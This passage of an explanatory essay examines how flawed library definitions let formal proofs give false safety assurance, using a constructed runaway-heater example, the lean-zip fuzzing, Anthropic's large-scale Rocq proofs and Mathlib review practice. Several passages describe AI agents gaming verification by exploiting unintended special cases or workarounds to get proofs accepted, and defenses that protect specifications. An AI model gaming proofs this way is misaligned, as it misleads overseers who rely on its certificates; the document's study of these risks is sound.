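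This model is too wide, which makes it less dangerous than it sounds. Nobody could use it to prove that the program computes ChaCha20, because the proof would get stuck at the first rotation. F* verified a weaker property, such as that the program never stops with an error, but a user who sees the word "verified" may wrongly assume that the program was proved to compute ChaCha20. Symbolic Software counts 113 operations that the library introduces by axiom in this way, about 19% of its model of whole numbers, and notes that HACL* instead defines rotation in terms of simpler operations.

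Symbolic Software also found that hax works well on loops with a fixed number of steps and arithmetic within explicit bounds. In both cases, the proofs are real, and F* rejects code that doesn't meet its stated conditions.

### Testing a verified compression program

A result from April 2026 shows how well verified code can withstand attack. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

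The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified program. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early, then asked it to find faults. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of damaged or random inputs. Over about 19 hours, they ran the code more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code.

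They did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives has no theorems, and it accepted whatever size a file declared for its contents without checking it. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write far more. Lean's logic has no such limit on the size of a number, so no proof about lean-zip could have revealed the problem. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

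The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, so their results are weaker evidence about whether lean-zip's definitions are right. The theorem about compressing and decompressing would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. Lean-zip also has proofs about the individual stages of the zlib format, and a reader would have to compare those with the published standard.

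## How a wrong definition reaches a safety specification

Some researchers also want formal guarantees for AI systems that control power stations or manage companies' computers. Unlike the zlib format, these systems have no published standard to compare a specification with. Proofs about them would need definitions of safety and of the outside world, and much of the vocabulary would come from shared libraries.

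### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

- The world model is a formal description of the system's environment and how it changes. It need not be complete, but it should include every future effect that matters for safety.
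- The safety specification is a formal statement of what the system must never do or must always do.
- The verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. Its output can be a proof, or something weaker, such as a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The most visible progress in 2026 has been with ordinary software, whose environment is easier to describe. Slides from Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation present AI tools for writing and checking specifications, and a staged plan to verify the protocols behind the messaging app Signal. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of Signal's reference code, down to the machine instructions. In October, the start-up &Truth raised $70 million from AI-safety and venture-capital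 investors to automate such proofs, according to *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026).

### A shared vocabulary

Even a modest world model needs real numbers and time, and perhaps probability, differential equations or a description of a processor. A specification needs words like "maximum", "distance" and "eventually". The verifier needs theorems that connect these, and a definition of probability if it outputs a probability bound. Few people would want to build these definitions and theorems from scratch for every system. &Truth, for instance, is building on Lean and CSLib, and Kim reports that it plans to release its own foundational libraries as open source.

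Reuse helps weak provers most, because an AI system that could never develop real analysis by itself can still cite Mathlib's theorems. But the prover works mainly with the theorems about a definition. It can use the fact that a non-empty bounded set has a least upper bound without checking what value Mathlib assigns to other sets. If the definition is wrong or has a surprising special case, the prover inherits the problem along with the theorems. A stronger prover is more able to detect the problem, but the task doesn't require it to check the definition.

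### A runaway heater that passes

This example is constructed for illustration. The requirement for a heater is that its peak temperature must not exceed 90 degrees. Because of a fault, the controller never switches the heater off, and the world model gives the temperature after t minutes as T(t) = 20 + 10t. It reaches 90 degrees after seven minutes and keeps rising. The fault gets through as follows:

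1. Mathlib gives every set of real numbers a supremum. If the set has no upper bound, the supremum is the placeholder value 0.
2. A shared library of safety terms defines the peak of T as the supremum of all its readings, `sSup (Set.range T)`. This is the right number for any heater whose temperature stays within some limit.
3. The safety specification is that the peak of T is at most 90. A reviewer who compares it with the requirement finds that they match word for word.
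4. The prover shows that the readings have no upper bound: for any number M, the reading at time |M| is 20 + 10|M|, which is greater than M. The peak is therefore 0, and 0 is at most 90.
5. Lean accepts the proof, and `#print axioms` lists only the standard axioms. The manufacturer issues a certificate that the peak temperature never exceeds 90 degrees.

If a heater's temperature levelled off at 95 degrees, its peak would be 95 and nobody could prove that it meets the specification. The specification therefore rejects a heater that runs slightly too hot, even though it accepts a worse one that heats up forever.

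The result also depends on 0 being on the safe side of the limit. For a freezer that must stay below −18 degrees, a runaway temperature would again have a peak of 0, which is above −18, so the proof would fail, as it should.

Safety specifications often cover all future times, so a simple formula with no end time is a natural model. No real heater gets infinitely hot, and the specification would work if the model covered only the first ten minutes, because the peak would then be 120.

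The best repair is to require that T(t) is at most 90 for every t. At eight minutes the reading is 100, so this statement is false and cannot be proved. When there is at least one reading and the readings are bounded, the old specification was correct and the new one is equivalent to it. Another repair is to take the supremum in the extended real numbers, where a set with no upper bound has supremum ∞.

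The supremum makes sense only for bounded sets, so the developer has to prove that the heater's readings are bounded. A third possible repair, adding boundedness to the theorem as an assumption, would not work. The statement "if the readings are bounded, then the peak is at most 90" is vacuously true for the runaway heater because its readings are not bounded, so the heater would pass again.

Derivatives have the same problem as suprema. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, give the example of the rule that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹. Mathlib has one version with no conditions, which relies on the placeholder 0 where no derivative exists. Another version covers only derivatives that exist, and it requires x ≠ 0 or p ≥ 1. Suppose somebody used the derivative with the placeholder to define the speed of a robot arm. If the arm jumped instantly between positions, its speed would be 0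 before and after the jump, and the placeholder would make it 0 at the jump too, so the arm would satisfy any speed limit.

### Errors that give false assurance

A safety theorem has the form "if the environment behaves as the world model allows, then the system's behaviour is safe". The world model is in the hypothesis and the specification is in the conclusion, so the rule for wrong definitions of "prime number" carries over:

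| | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Too wide** | Allows events that cannot happen. The proof is harder and may be impossible, but if it succeeds, it covers the real environment | Counts dangerous behaviour as safe. **False assurance** |
| **Too narrow** | Leaves out events that do happen. **False assurance** | Counts safe behaviour as dangerous. The proof may be impossible |

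The heater belongs in the upper right cell. Chapar's model of a network that never delivers a packet twice belongs in the lower left.

This is why *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that a world model overapproximate the relevant effects where feasible, allowing too much rather than too little. But a world model that allows everything makes nearly every safety theorem false. There is no equally simple advice for library definitions, since the same definition can appear in both the world model and the specification. Suppose an engineer's world model assumes that the peak load on a transformer is at most 100 kilowatts. Mathlib's convention lets in loads that grow without limit, so the world model is too wide and the engineer can't prove that the transformer survives. Here the engineer would discover, within a day or so, the same convention that let the heater through.

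Negation swaps the rows here too. If the specification is "the system never causes harm", leaving a kind of harm out of the definition makes the proof easier.

### Why search favours these errors

As with "prime number", people go back to the definitions when a proof fails but not when it succeeds. So even if people make errors that block a proof as often as the dangerous ones that let it succeed, most of the errors left in finished work will be dangerous.

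A prover's limitations make this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 specifications of systems, 980 of them correct and true, and 20 so much weaker than intended that any prover can prove them. A prover that manages half of the correct ones finishes 490 of those and all 20 of the weak ones, so about 4% of its successes are false assurances. A weaker prover that manages only a tenth of the correct ones finishes 98 and the same 20, and the share rises to 17%. (These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them.)

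Pressure adds to this problem. A person with a deadline or an AI agent rewarded for accepted proofs will try many approaches, and a proof that relies on an unintended special case counts as a success. Freer and Subramanian note that a language model may find workarounds to make Lean code compile even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Developers have started to guard against this. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which agents built verified checkers for the output of automatic solvers, notes that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can verify correct software. Its setup therefore trusts no agent or solver by default and protects the specifications. It concludes that the reward can't be gamed "through the solver". DeepMind's provers likewise get credit only for proofs of already approved specifications.

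These precautions stop an agent from changing the specification. They wouldn't have caught the problem with the heater, because nobody changed anything. The weakness was already in a library that the approved specification relied on.

### Has this happened?

No deployed AI safety specification is publicly known to have failed because of a wrong or misapplied library definition. This isn't very reassuring, because few deployed AI systems, if any, seem to have a formal safety specification that could fail this way. The nearest documented cases are in ordinary software. For example, IronFleet's specification would have allowed a server to carry out the same bank transfer twice.

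AI companies already use proof assistants on software for AI agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked a Claude model to formalize Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think the bugs are real and the method is good at finding them, but they add that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct.

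### What the proofs about 123 libraries rely on

Anthropic and the company Theorem have done something similar on a much larger scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 22 October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are in Rocq, so they don't use Mathlib's conventions, but they do share other definitions.

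The specifications come from fuzz harnesses, short test programs that call a library with random input and watch for crashes. Many open-source projects already have them. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system turns a harness into a theorem. It compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, an openly published processor design, and adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It then combines this program with Theorem's formal model of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the statement that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand. Claude looks for a proof, and if it finds a bug instead, it patches the library and starts again with the new program.

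The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs come to about 180 million lines. Hardly anyone needs to read them. What a user has to trust, as Lim and colleagues list it, is much smaller:

- the harness and the exact theorem, which must capture what the user means by "correct";
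- the model of RISC-V and of single-threaded Linux processes;
- the Rocq checker, and the computer it runs on.

A bad harness affects one proof, but a mistake in the processor model or in the program that generates the theorems could affect all 239. If the model left out something real processors do, it would be too narrow a world model, so the 239 successful proofs would be no evidence against the omission. OpenNET mentions several things the model does leave out, including multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) and hardware that misbehaves.

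In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it matches a formal description of Python's standard implementation. Here the developers could also compare the interpreter with the standard implementation itself. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both, and 99.95% gave the same result. The roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

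Lim and colleagues think the harness is the weakest part. They illustrate this with a small library they wrote, which has functions to open a data stream, read from it and close it. The read function should stop at the end of the data, but it compares the requested length with the total length of the stream instead of the remaining length. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests another 40, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the remaining length equals the total length, so the harness never crashes and the proof succeeds.

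In the table's terms, the harness is a world model in which every program reads once. The opposite mistake is to let the harness call the functions in any order. It will then eventually read from a stream it never opened, and the crash will make the theorem false even though the fault is not in the library.

Their alternative, a "verification harness", treats its input as a list of calls and carries out only those that the library's documentation allows. They built such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, the original harnesses called 22% of a library's public functions, and the new ones called 89%. Coverage rose from 6.5% to 100% for cJSON, a JSON parser, and from 58% to 93% for zlib.

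A harness that calls 6.5% of a library's functions may run much more than 6.5% of its code, because those functions can call others. More importantly, nobody has yet proved the theorems that the new harnesses produce. Lim and colleagues released them as challenges and expect them to be much harder, because the prover has to describe every state that a library can reach after any number of permitted calls. The new harnesses are also definitions that could be wrong. AI agents worked out the rules from code and documentation, and the researchers checked them by what they call light-weight inspection. If a rule forbids something that real programs do, the theorem will again fail to cover it. But the researchers did find new bugs when they used the new harnesses for ordinary testing, which suggests that the old harnesses were missing something.

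Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic, and a similar library. Each has more than 2,000 public functions, so they thought the resulting harness would be too long for anyone to review properly.

### When somebody corrects a definition

Suppose the maintainers of the safety library notice their mistake and redefine the peak using the extended real numbers. The next time the heater's manufacturer updates the library, the proof stops compiling, because the peak is now ∞. Somebody investigates and finds the fault in the controller.

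A definition that gives false assurance makes the theorem too weak. Correcting the definition makes the theorem stronger, so the old proof will often fail.

But a change that strengthens one user's theorem can weaken another's, and a weakened theorem usually still compiles. When Mathlib narrowed its definition of a manifold, for example, theorems about all manifolds still compiled but covered fewer objects. That was harmless, but the same kind of change might not be in a safety case. Suppose a shared network model allows packets to arrive twice, and its maintainers remove this possibility because it complicates everyone's proofs. Every theorem of the form "on this network, the system is safe" is still true but no longer covers duplicate packets, and a team that was relying on that coverage gets no error message.

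An update to Isabelle in August 2020 had the opposite effect and broke a lot of proofs at once. It concerned the lexicographic product, which orders pairs the way a dictionary orders words. In the usual definition, (a, b) comes before (a′, b′) if a comes before a′, or if a = a′ and b comes before b′. This works if "comes before" is strict, like <. If it is ≤, then (1, 5) comes before (1, 2), because 1 ≤ 1 already satisfies the first condition and the second numbers never matter. A contributor named Stepan proposed adding the condition a ≠ a′, presumably to deal with such cases.

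The revision broke entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of work in Isabelle. Jasmin Blanchette, two of whose entries broke, asked Lawrence Paulson to reverse it soon and said somebody should have checked first how the Archive used the definition. Paulson didn't like the change either, after what he called a wasted week. Klein (2020), in *lex_prod changes*, agreed with Blanchette and thought it bad form to make the change without repairing the Archive at the same time. Klein also wanted a quick reversal, because authors might otherwise start adapting their entries to the new definition, and the reversal would then break those entries again.

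Blanchette wrote that experience with orders and quasi-orders made the reasons for the old definition clear. A quasi-order allows ties between different things, as when we rank words by length. "Cat" and "dog" tie, so each counts as coming before the other. With ties like this, the extra condition in the revised definition causes a problem. (cat, 2) comes before (dog, 5), because the words differ and the first is no longer than the second. For the same reason, (dog, 5) comes before (cat, 1). But (cat, 2) doesn't come before (cat, 1), because the words are equal and 2 is greater than 1. The resulting order is therefore not transitive, which makes it of little use. The old definition always gives a transitive order if the two orders that go into it are transitive.

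So each version was wrong for somebody. The two mean the same thing for strict orders, but an added condition can still break a proof. The proof's author can then tell that something changed, but not whether the meaning did.

In the Mathlib discussion that Chow started, Johannes Schmitt suggested a gentler method of adding the new definition beside the old one, proving how they are related and letting people move over. Johan Commelin replied that pushing such changes through immediately had kept the library coherent, although this might become harder as it grows. Oliver Nash pointed out that keeping alternatives makes lemmas harder to find. If a lemma has five assumptions and each can be written in two ways, it has 32 versions, and a user who needs a particular one has about a 3% chance of finding it. In a safety library, keeping both definitions would also mean that anyone who did nothing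 would keep the faulty one.

A Lean project records the exact version of Mathlib it uses, so a correction to Mathlib does not affect the project until somebody updates the recorded version. A manufacturer with a finished product and a valid certificate has little reason to update.

AI agents may also make broken proofs a less reliable warning that a definition has changed. Lim and colleagues envision agents rechecking and repairing proofs as a library changes. If the new theorem is false, as with the heater, the agents will be unable to prove it and somebody will have to investigate. But if they can repair the proof, people may not learn that the definition changed unless the system reports changes in meaning separately.

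### Does reuse spread errors or expose them?

The case against shared definitions is that one mistake can reach every project that imports them, and those projects can't serve as checks on each other. If a shared definition of "peak" is wrong, two teams that use it to verify the same controller independently will make the same mistake.

The case for shared definitions is that examining them closely is worth the effort. DeepMind's proofs about Signal come to about 6.5 million lines, and according to Chaudhuri and colleagues they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that a reader has to trust, or one line in 250. Several projects also share Sail, a description of RISC-V maintained by a task group. The Ethereum Foundation lists it among the things to trust in partial proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly.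 Another SP1 proof project, on Lean's package index Reservoir, uses Sail as the "ground-truth definition of RISC-V". An error in Sail would affect both projects, but each also gives people a reason to look for errors.

Without shared definitions, definitions would vary more, and not all of that variety would be useful. Alex Meiburg remarked in Chow's thread that "graph", "tree" and "polygon" each have many non-equivalent definitions. If ten safety teams each wrote their own definition of "collision", some would probably get it wrong, and their results would be hard to combine.

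Suppose that 100 projects each write their own definition, and 5% of such definitions are wrong. Then about five projects have a faulty guarantee. If they all share one definition instead, and extra scrutiny lowers its chance of error to 0.5%, the expected number of faulty guarantees falls to 0.5. But there is then a 1 in 200 chance that all 100 guarantees fail together, and otherwise none do. Sharing looks clearly better for ordinary software, but this is less obvious for systems where a simultaneous failure would be a disaster.

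The calculation also assumes that use by many projects exposes errors, but whether it does depends on where the definition sits. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system. AI agents wrote most of the proof's 1.6 million lines and were free to change the specifications of individual functions. The project doesn't fully trust those specifications, and doesn't have to, because each is used twice. The agents must first prove that the function meets its specification, which fails if the specification guarantees too much. They must then use the specification to prove things about the rest of the system, which fails if it guarantees too little. If two parts of the system are inconsistent with each other, Rocq rejects the final theorem.

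Definitions at the edges get only half of this test. Nobody proves that the real processor meets the processor model, and nobody uses the final theorem to prove anything further. A safety specification is also at the edge, so it can be too weak without making any later proof fail.

The heater example also shows that years of use and expert attention to Mathlib's supremum would not have prevented the mistake, because the definition itself isn't wrong. The mistake was to use it for a peak without checking whether the readings were bounded, in a few lines that perhaps one team had read.

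Reuse seems worthwhile for basic mathematics and for models that people can test against real machines. It helps much less with the top layer of a safety case, which somebody has to write anew for each system. Even the part that a reader must trust can be long. At 50 lines to a page, the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs would fill 520 pages.

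## How people review definitions

Someone has to read the definitions behind a theorem or find evidence that makes reading them unnecessary. A careful reviewer starts by identifying exactly which definitions there are to read.

### Fixing the statement

On the Lean forum, Dillies (2025) listed the checks to make when somebody announces a proof, starting with the statement "and all definitions leading up to it". Dillies also said that the community had no "gold standard" for such checks. The Lean Language Reference now uses that term for comparator, the tool that matches a proof against a trusted file. According to Lean's website, the tool launched in June 2026.

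Comparator needs two files. The "challenge" contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and somebody has to write it, or at least check it, on a machine that has never run the solver's code. The "solution" contains the same theorem with a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, so that code in it can't tamper with the challenge. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, a successful run then guarantees three things:

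1. The theorem in the solution has the same statement as the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses directly or indirectly.
2. The proof uses only permitted axioms.
3. Lean's kernel accepts the proof. With the `--paranoid` option, several independently written kernels must accept it too.

The first guarantee rules out a trick the Lean community warns about, in which someone redefines the natural numbers or their addition and then "proves" something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator would reject the solution because its natural numbers differ from those in the challenge.

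The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. For honest work it describes three lighter checks: the two blue ticks beside a theorem in the editor, which show that the kernel has accepted it; `#print axioms`; and lean4checker, a program that runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. All of these checks, including comparator, are meaningful only if the formal statement has its intended meaning.

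So this step doesn't catch any errors of meaning. If a definition in Mathlib is wrong, the challenge and the solution both import it, so they still match. The proof about the runaway heater would pass, and every kernel would accept it.

### Definitions that the solver fills in

Some challenges leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, as Formal Conjectures does with open-ended questions. For these, comparator checks that the definition has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms, but it can't check whether the definition is a reasonable answer.

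In the documentation's example, a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "True" or "False", but a solver can give the Riemann hypothesis itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, of every definition a solver supplies.

In another of its examples, the solver has to supply a number and prove that it is greater than 37. The answer 38 is good because the theorem contains everything the question required. In the Riemann example, whoever asked the question also wanted an informative answer, but the formal statement doesn't include that requirement.

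### Reading the definitions against a source

Once the list of definitions is fixed, someone has to compare them with a textbook or paper. For Mathlib's definitions, readers rely largely on people having made this comparison before the definitions were accepted into the library.

Anyone may comment on a proposed addition to Mathlib. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers*, an appointed team of reviewers passes promising proposals to the maintainers, who make the final decision. In slides for an earlier seminar in Bonn, Rothgang counted 53 reviewers, 26 of them maintainers, for 116,000 definitions. That is about 4,500 definitions per maintainer, although software generated many of the definitions.

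The Lean community's *Mathlib's values* calls checking whether definitions are correct perhaps the most important function of review. Reviewers give non-trivial definitions the most attention. They look for several things besides the formula:

- **A description in ordinary language.** Mathlib requires one for every definition. A linter reports missing descriptions, but a person has to judge whether they are accurate. The comment on Mathlib's finite Turing machines, for example, claims that each stack is finite, which the code doesn't require.
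- **A source.** The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* encourages contributors to cite the literature they are formalizing. It treats this as a check that the material is relevant, but a citation also gives reviewers something to compare the definition with.
- **Warnings.** If a definition is safe only under certain conditions, the description should mention them.
- **Lemmas.** A new definition should come with theorems that use it.

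The guide also asks whether a definition is the best way to formalize its concept, and adds "very difficult!" The best choice depends mostly on convenience. Mathlib, for instance, represents a list of length n as an ordinary list with a proof that its length is n, because types that depend on a number are awkward to use.

Comparing a formal definition with its source works best when the two are similar, but Mathlib's definitions often differ from their sources. Its contributors prefer definitions that cover as many situations as possible, and *Mathlib's values* mentions the library's infinite-dimensional manifolds with approval. No textbook that Rothgang knew of defined manifolds so generally, so a reviewer couldn't have found the missing condition by comparing Mathlib's definition with a textbook's. Some of Mathlib's definitions exist only to make formalization easier and have no source.

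A definition can also match its source word for word and still be wrong. The heater's specification read "the peak is at most 90", just as the requirement did. The error was in a placeholder value several definitions further down.

Reviewers are also short of time. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark of proposed changes to Mathlib, describes human review as the bottleneck in the library's growth. Many reviewers refuse to look at contributions unless a human wrote them, partly because newcomers learn from review. This protects Mathlib but leaves AI-written definitions to libraries like Tau Ceti, where AI systems also do the reviewing.

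### Asking for theorems about a definition

In the thread started by rzeta0, Daniel Weber recommended proving many facts about a definition. A definition that has all the properties it should is less likely to be wrong, though Weber thought nothing could remove the risk entirely.

Some facts rule out much more than others. Loeffler and Stoll list several that they proved about Mathlib's zeta function:

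- ζ(2) = π²/6. This would expose a crude mistake, but the constant function π²/6 has the same value at 2.
- Euler's formula writes ζ(s) as a product over the prime numbers. It fixes every value of ζ where the real part of s is greater than 1, and no others.
- The functional equation relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). Together with Euler's formula, it also fixes ζ where the real part is below 0.

These three facts don't determine ζ in the strip between 0 and 1, the region that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Someone could change ζ symmetrically inside the strip and all three would still hold. The further theorem that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1 rules this out.

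Examples also help, but people come up with objects that should satisfy a definition much more readily than objects that shouldn't. They are therefore more likely to notice when a definition is too narrow than when it is too wide. For example, Mathlib had proofs that spheres are manifolds long before anyone asked whether the Koch snowflake is one.

A characterization theorem is the strongest test of this kind. It shows that a definition has properties that only the intended concept has, so a reader who accepts the theorem doesn't need to check the construction. *Mathlib's values* calls such a theorem the ideal and allows a partial characterization where a complete one isn't possible.

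### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began when Peter Scholze challenged people to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, completed a Lean proof of it in July 2022.

The theorem concerns a profinite set S (a space built from finite sets), the space M of certain measures on S, and a *p*-Banach space V (a kind of complete vector space). It states that the groups Ext¹(M, V), Ext²(M, V) and so on are all zero. Roughly, Ext¹(A, B) describes the different ways to build a larger object from A and B.

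Much of the work went into expressing this. Buzzard (2025) recalled that fewer than ten lines of the original text reduced the theorem to a statement about undergraduate-level objects. The community formalized the proof of that statement in six months, then took over a year to formalize the reduction. Lean had no Ext groups when the project began.

*Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, a Lean community blog post by Topaz, reports that the team joked they could have "accidentally" defined Ext to be zero. The theorem would then have been trivial, and Lean would have accepted it. To convince themselves and others that they hadn't done this, the team added a folder of examples written for mathematicians with little experience of Lean.

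The examples cover the mistakes that would have made the theorem easier to prove:

| Object | Place in the theorem | Dangerous mistake | What the folder shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profinite sets | Hypothesis | Too few of them | Every compact, Hausdorff, totally disconnected space gives one |
| *p*-Banach spaces | Hypothesis | Too few, perhaps only the zero space | A standard space of infinite sequences is one |
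| Measures | Inside Ext | M is zero, so Ext is too | M matches a second definition |
| Ext | Conclusion | Ext is always zero | Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n |

The last entry is a textbook exercise. ℤ/n is the group of whole numbers modulo n. For n = 2, two copies of ℤ/2 can form a commutative group in two ways, as the numbers modulo 4 or as pairs of numbers modulo 2. So Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ/2) has two elements, and a definition that always gave zero would fail the test.

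This calculation checks only one family of cases, so the team also proved a theorem that characterizes Ext. A δ-functor is a sequence of constructions, numbered from 0, with maps that link each one to the next and satisfy certain conditions. Ext is a δ-functor whose construction 0 gives the ordinary maps from one object to another. They showed that Ext is "universal", meaning that any map from its construction 0 to that of another δ-functor extends to the whole sequence in exactly one way. Any two universal δ-functors that start with the same construction are essentially identical, so this determines Ext completely.

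Readers who rely on this theorem must still check the definitions it uses. Mathlib had no definition of a δ-functor, so the team wrote one. If they had forgotten the maps that link the constructions, the sequence that starts correctly and is zero from then on would also have been universal, because there is exactly one map from zero to anything. A version of Ext that was zero from Ext¹ onwards would then have passed, although the exercise about ℤ/n would still have exposed it.

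The folder treats the real numbers in the same way, with a proof that Lean's real numbers are an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and that any other such field matches them in exactly one way. A reader who knows this characterization doesn't need to see how Mathlib constructs the real numbers. However, the match covers only addition, multiplication and order. Two such fields could still have different placeholder values for the supremum of an unbounded set, so the theorem doesn't help a reader notice the problem with the heater.

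### Writing the tests first

*Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) explains the reasoning behind the folder. The main theorem depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib, which is too many to expect a reader to study. A list of well-chosen properties is much shorter. Nobody can prove that a formal definition matches an idea in someone's head, but a reader can infer that it does, as the best explanation of the evidence. Commelin and Topaz compare this to the "duck test", which says that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck.

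They also recommend writing such properties before the definition exists. In Lean, one can declare Ext with `sorry` in place of its definition, then state that Ext⁰ gives the ordinary maps and that the Ext groups fit into long exact sequences, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Others can use these statements at once, and somebody fills in the definition later. This turned out to be convenient when the team had to extend Ext to more complicated objects, because proofs that relied only on the stated properties kept working.

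The order also matters for review, because an author who writes the tests after the definition may be tempted to choose ones that it passes. But tests written in advance can be incomplete. For example, the two properties of Ext above exclude the version that is always zero but would allow one with extra groups added from Ext¹ onwards, and only the universal property excludes both versions.

Commelin and Topaz thought that subtle mistakes that make a theorem trivial would be rare in practice, because an honest mathematician writing a formal proof is guided by a mental picture of the objects. This argument is reasonable for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, but weaker when AI agents write both the definitions and the proofs. Buzzard has always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions.

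### Comparing two independent definitions

If no characterization theorem is available, a reviewer can ask for a second definition and a proof that it agrees with the first. The table's entry for measures is an example. The project's main definition divides S into finitely many pieces, gives each piece a number, and repeats this with finer and finer pieces. The second definition treats a measure as a rule that assigns a number to every continuous function on S, as an integral does. The team proved that the two definitions give the same object. A mistake in only one of them would probably have blocked the proof.

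Comparing the two definitions would not reveal a mistake common to both. The same team wrote them, and both use Lean's real numbers and the project's profinite sets. The comparison is more informative if different people work from different sources, as with Höhn's finite groups and Tau Ceti's.

The main objection is that equivalent definitions multiply the work, because every lemma might need a version for each of them. Oliver Nash worried about this when he calculated that a lemma could have 32 forms. Gusakov and colleagues describe a "combinatorial explosion" of definitions in graph theory.

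One can define a matroid by its independent sets or by its bases, which are the largest independent sets. Mathlib's definition includes both, along with the condition that a set is independent exactly when some basis contains it. Someone who has only one of the two uses a function called a constructor to supply the rest. Constructors can also handle other definitions of a matroid, and all the later lemmas are about a single type. With six equivalent definitions, connecting the others to the main one takes five constructions, whereas connecting every pair would take fifteen.

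This doesn't solve the problem with graphs, because simple graphs, directed graphs and multigraphs are different concepts, so no theorem can show that their definitions agree. But a second definition that serves only as a check doesn't have to burden the library. The Liquid Tensor team put theirs in the examples folder, where nobody has to build on it.

### Auditing the proof of the Kepler conjecture

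Reviewers may also examine a whole project after it is finished. The best-documented attempt concerns the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal spheres can fill at most about 74% of space, the share they fill when stacked the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. According to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), a retrospective, twelve referees checked it for years until they gave up, exhausted. Hales then organized a formal proof, called Flyspeck, which took about 20 person-years and ended in 2014.

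Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), pointed out that such projects had received little if any independent scrutiny themselves. He proposed an audit in three stages:

1. Run the whole project again and identify the final theorem.
2. Export the proof, step by step, to a second proof assistant that the auditor trusts.
3. In the second system, examine the display settings, the axioms, the final statement and every definition it depends on.

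An auditor should assume that a proof's authors may have cheated. To show why, Adams printed a piece of Flyspeck's code in which he had changed an exponent from 2 to 4 and hidden a few characters that made the false formula provable. He challenged readers to find them. Exporting the proof would expose the trick without anyone reading the code.

The display settings matter because HOL Light, the proof assistant that checked most of Flyspeck, can show a misleading formula. It lets users name a variable "!y. y", where "!" means "for all". The trivial statement that some x equals this variable then appears as "there is an x such that every y equals x". Adams exported the proof to HOL Zero, a small system designed to avoid such ambiguities.

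He tried the method on the main part of Flyspeck. The export took about seven hours and the import into HOL Zero about six. He found no added axioms. He then read the final statement, which is that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V.

The formula looks nothing like the original conjecture, so Adams explained the connection. The points of V are the centres of spheres of radius 1. Each sphere has volume 4π/3 and the ball has volume 4πr³/3, so dividing the number of points by r³ gives the proportion of the ball that the spheres fill. By the theorem, this is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r shrinks to nothing, which leaves π/√18, or about 74%. (Some spheres stick out of the ball, but too few to affect the limit.)

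He next checked the definition of a packing, which requires any two distinct points to be at least 2 apart. This is correct for spheres of radius 1. If somebody had typed 3 instead, the theorem would have covered only much looser arrangements and been far easier to prove.

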